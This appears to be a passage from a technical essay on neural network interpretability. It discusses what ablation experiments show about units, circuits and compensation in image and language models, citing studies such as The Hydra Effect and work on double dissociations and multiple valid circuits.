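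Zeroing the face-selective units in all layers lowered this accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten categories where it fell most, while zeroing the scene-selective units raised it by 2.4 points on the same categories. Prince and colleagues chose the categories using one set of images and measured the damage on another, so the contrast is not just a result of picking the worst cases. When they zeroed random units instead, matching the number zeroed in each layer, the damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories.

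A group's selectivity also predicted fairly well which categories would lose accuracy without it. The more strongly a category activated the group's units in the intact network, the more accuracy on that category tended to fall, with an average correlation of −0.57. For random groups, the correlation was close to zero.

Even here, the units' names are a weaker guide to their function than they seem. ImageNet has no category for faces. Without the face units, performance fell most on categories that included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear in pictures with people. Without the word units, the network was worse at recognising insects and padlocks. The face units are named after the pictures researchers used to find them, much as a "Donkey Kong transistor" is named after the game used to test it.

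### Double dissociation

If suppressing a set of channels lowers accuracy on dogs by 40 points and on cars by 5, the set may be specific to dogs, or dogs may be harder to recognise, so any damage affects them first. If suppressing a second set harms cars much more than dogs, difficulty becomes an unlikely explanation, because the harder class would suffer more both times. This pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation, supports the second premise. The face and scene units in AlexNet are an example.

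A double dissociation requires both halves, which is easy to miss when a study combines them into one number. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an experiment on 17 language models, with neurons selected for Chinese or for English by activation times gradient. Let $D_t(S)$ be the rise in loss on language $t$ when the set $S$ is suppressed. The two selectivities are

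$$s_{\text{zh}} = D_{\text{zh}}(S_{\text{zh}}) - D_{\text{en}}(S_{\text{zh}}), \qquad s_{\text{en}} = D_{\text{en}}(S_{\text{en}}) - D_{\text{zh}}(S_{\text{en}}).$$

The sum of $s_{\text{zh}}$ and $s_{\text{en}}$ was significantly positive in all 17 models. So was $s_{\text{zh}}$ alone, but $s_{\text{en}}$ was not reliably positive. If $s_{\text{zh}}$ were 5 and $s_{\text{en}}$ were −1, the sum would be 4, even though suppressing the "English" neurons would harm Chinese more than English. Which language looked easier to localise also depended on how the neurons were selected. The experiment is good evidence that the two sets differ in their effects, but weaker evidence that each language has its own neurons.

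In the microprocessor, some transistors were necessary only for one game and others only for another, yet none of them was specialised for a game. A double dissociation like this can therefore show that damage to each part has a specific effect without showing that the part is specialised for the function lost.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The third premise is that no other set of the same size would do the damage. Random controls can't prove this, because they test so few of the possible sets. VGG-16 has about 8 × 10¹⁸ different sets of six channels. If only one in a billion were as damaging as the chosen set, there would still be almost 8 billion of them, and a thousand random draws would almost certainly include none of them.

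What random controls can show is that damaging sets are rare. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 5,228 neurons selected for their role in grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer did so in about 3.6%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a test of grammatical judgement on seven models. Removing the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. In both cases the chosen units were unusual. (A model that had broken down altogether would also change the grammatical category of many words, so the first result says little about the second premise.)

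Exhaustive searches are possible only in tiny networks, and they can find many circuits that perform the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit in it, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly.

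They also tried to interpret each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of over 45,000 explanations of one very small network. When they varied the width of the hidden layers, no network had exactly one explanation. The median number rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, even though they left out circuits that contained most of the network.

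To test whether a larger network also has many valid circuits, researchers trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Training small networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. A large network trained on many tasks might therefore have fewer explanations per task than a network of the same size trained on one toy task, but nobody has shown that it has only one.

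The circuits counted here are preserving sets, not sets whose removal does damage. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any that differ from another only by a superfluous connection, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 separate ways of computing XOR. They reply that size is a poor basis for choosing between circuits, because an entirely different explanation shouldn't be rejected for having one extra neuron. Uniqueness matters to someone who wants to say where the computation happens, but they point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

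The experiment by Bayazit and colleagues gives more direct evidence about damaging sets. Their repeated searches on GPT-2 found sets with almost no weights in common, and suppressing each set damaged the model's recall of the same facts. This refutes the third premise for those facts.

Testing preservation and damage together supports a weaker version of the premise. If suppressing more units never reduces the damage, every critical set overlaps with every preserving set. A set that is both critical and preserving therefore shares at least one unit with every other critical set and every other preserving set. More than one set can pass both tests, as $\{c_1, c_3\}$ and $\{c_2, c_3\}$ do in the three-channel network, but any two such sets must overlap.

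Hanna and colleagues study circuits that should pass both tests. To check for preservation, they run the model on a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replace all values outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". The circuit passes if the model still expects a plural verb. They find circuits for ten tasks in each of five language models. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as grammar, and the other five its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts.

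Circuits for different tasks testing linguistic form overlapped little, no more than one would expect if the model had no common region for language. Yet these circuits performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks testing language use. So circuits made of largely different parts can have related abilities, which a researcher who compared only their locations would miss.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

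In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the fourth premise on a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They then replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded how far the logit of the model's original answer fell.

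For most layers, suppression lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it may also break later layers. This happened because later layers changed their output in ways that raised the logit again. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of what the logit had lost. If one of these layers contributed 2 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the compensation.

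McGrath and colleagues found two mechanisms. Sometimes a later attention layer did more than it had in the intact model. In other cases, later MLPs that had been pushing the logit down pushed it down less. Suppose an early unit adds 1 to a logit and a single later unit responds to it.

| Mechanism | Later unit, intact model | Logit, intact | Later unit, early unit suppressed | Logit, suppressed |
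|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, the logit falls by 0.3 and the compensation is 0.7, but only takeover leaves the model with most of its original logit. With erasure, nothing replaces the early unit. The drop is small because later processing had already cancelled most of the unit's contribution, so 0.3 is a reasonable measure of the unit's net effect on the output. Both mechanisms are usually called "self-repair", although the term fits only takeover.

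Rushing and Nanda found that models also compensate for the removal of single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. On average across many layers, changes in normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough. This part of the "repair" is a side effect of arithmetic and doesn't require a backup unit.

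Much of the rest came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible changed with the text, so a researcher can't simply find them once and suppress them along with the head. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

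Later research suggests that erasure is a regular part of how many models work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent at the start of training and in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. Suppressing a layer in these models therefore also reduces the next layer's correction.

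Compensation can occur in image networks as well. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces. Some units responded to one person and others to several. Removing all units of either kind alone left recognition largely intact, and removing all the single-person units did about as much harm as removing a random 10% of the network. Removing both kinds did about as much harm as removing a random 30%. Each kind can evidently make up for the loss of the other, but the experiment doesn't show whether any remaining units change their activity or both kinds carried the information from the start. Recognition was measured with a separate classifier on each layer's activations. If the researchers retrained it after each removal, it could also have used information that the original network doesn't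 use.

When the fourth premise fails, a set usually looks less important than it is. A large drop despite compensation is still evidence that the network depends on the set, but a small drop is poor evidence that it doesn't. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about searches for circuits because a few components matter far more than the rest, and incomplete compensation will seldom hide them, although it can lead a search to wrongly include or exclude borderline cases.

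In a language model, researchers can check for compensation by suppressing the set twice, once as usual and once with all later units held at their original values. The second run measures the direct effect, and the difference between the two drops is the net response of the later units. This doesn't work in VGG-16 because it has no path around its layers, so holding all the later channels fixed would also fix the output. Researchers could instead hold only the dead units at zero. In the four-unit network from the discussion of preserving sets, holding $d$ at zero would reveal the damage from suppressing $a$. Either check shows whether the fourth premise holds for the suppressed set.

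### Dependence without location

Even a set of channels that satisfies all four premises may not be where the network computes the behaviour. For example, a network might work out in its early layers whether a picture contains a dog, then pass the answer to its last layer through three channels. Replacing these channels with their mean values removes only that answer, so the network can no longer recognise dogs but does everything else as before. Replacing any other three channels doesn't have the same effect, and no other part of the network compensates for the loss. Yet the three channels only carry a result that earlier layers computed. Researchers could discover this by examining what the channels receive and what later layers do with their output, but not from the size of the drop.

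If replacing the output of the set $S$ with $r$ causes a drop larger than the threshold on images that weren't used to choose the set, the experiment still shows that the intact network's performance on such images depends on $S$ under the replacement value $r$. This weaker claim doesn't require any of the four premises. It remains true if the damage is general, if replacing another set's output would do as much harm, or if later layers make up for part of the loss. It also remains true if the drop comes partly from a disturbance, because the network still needs the set's output to be something other than $r$.
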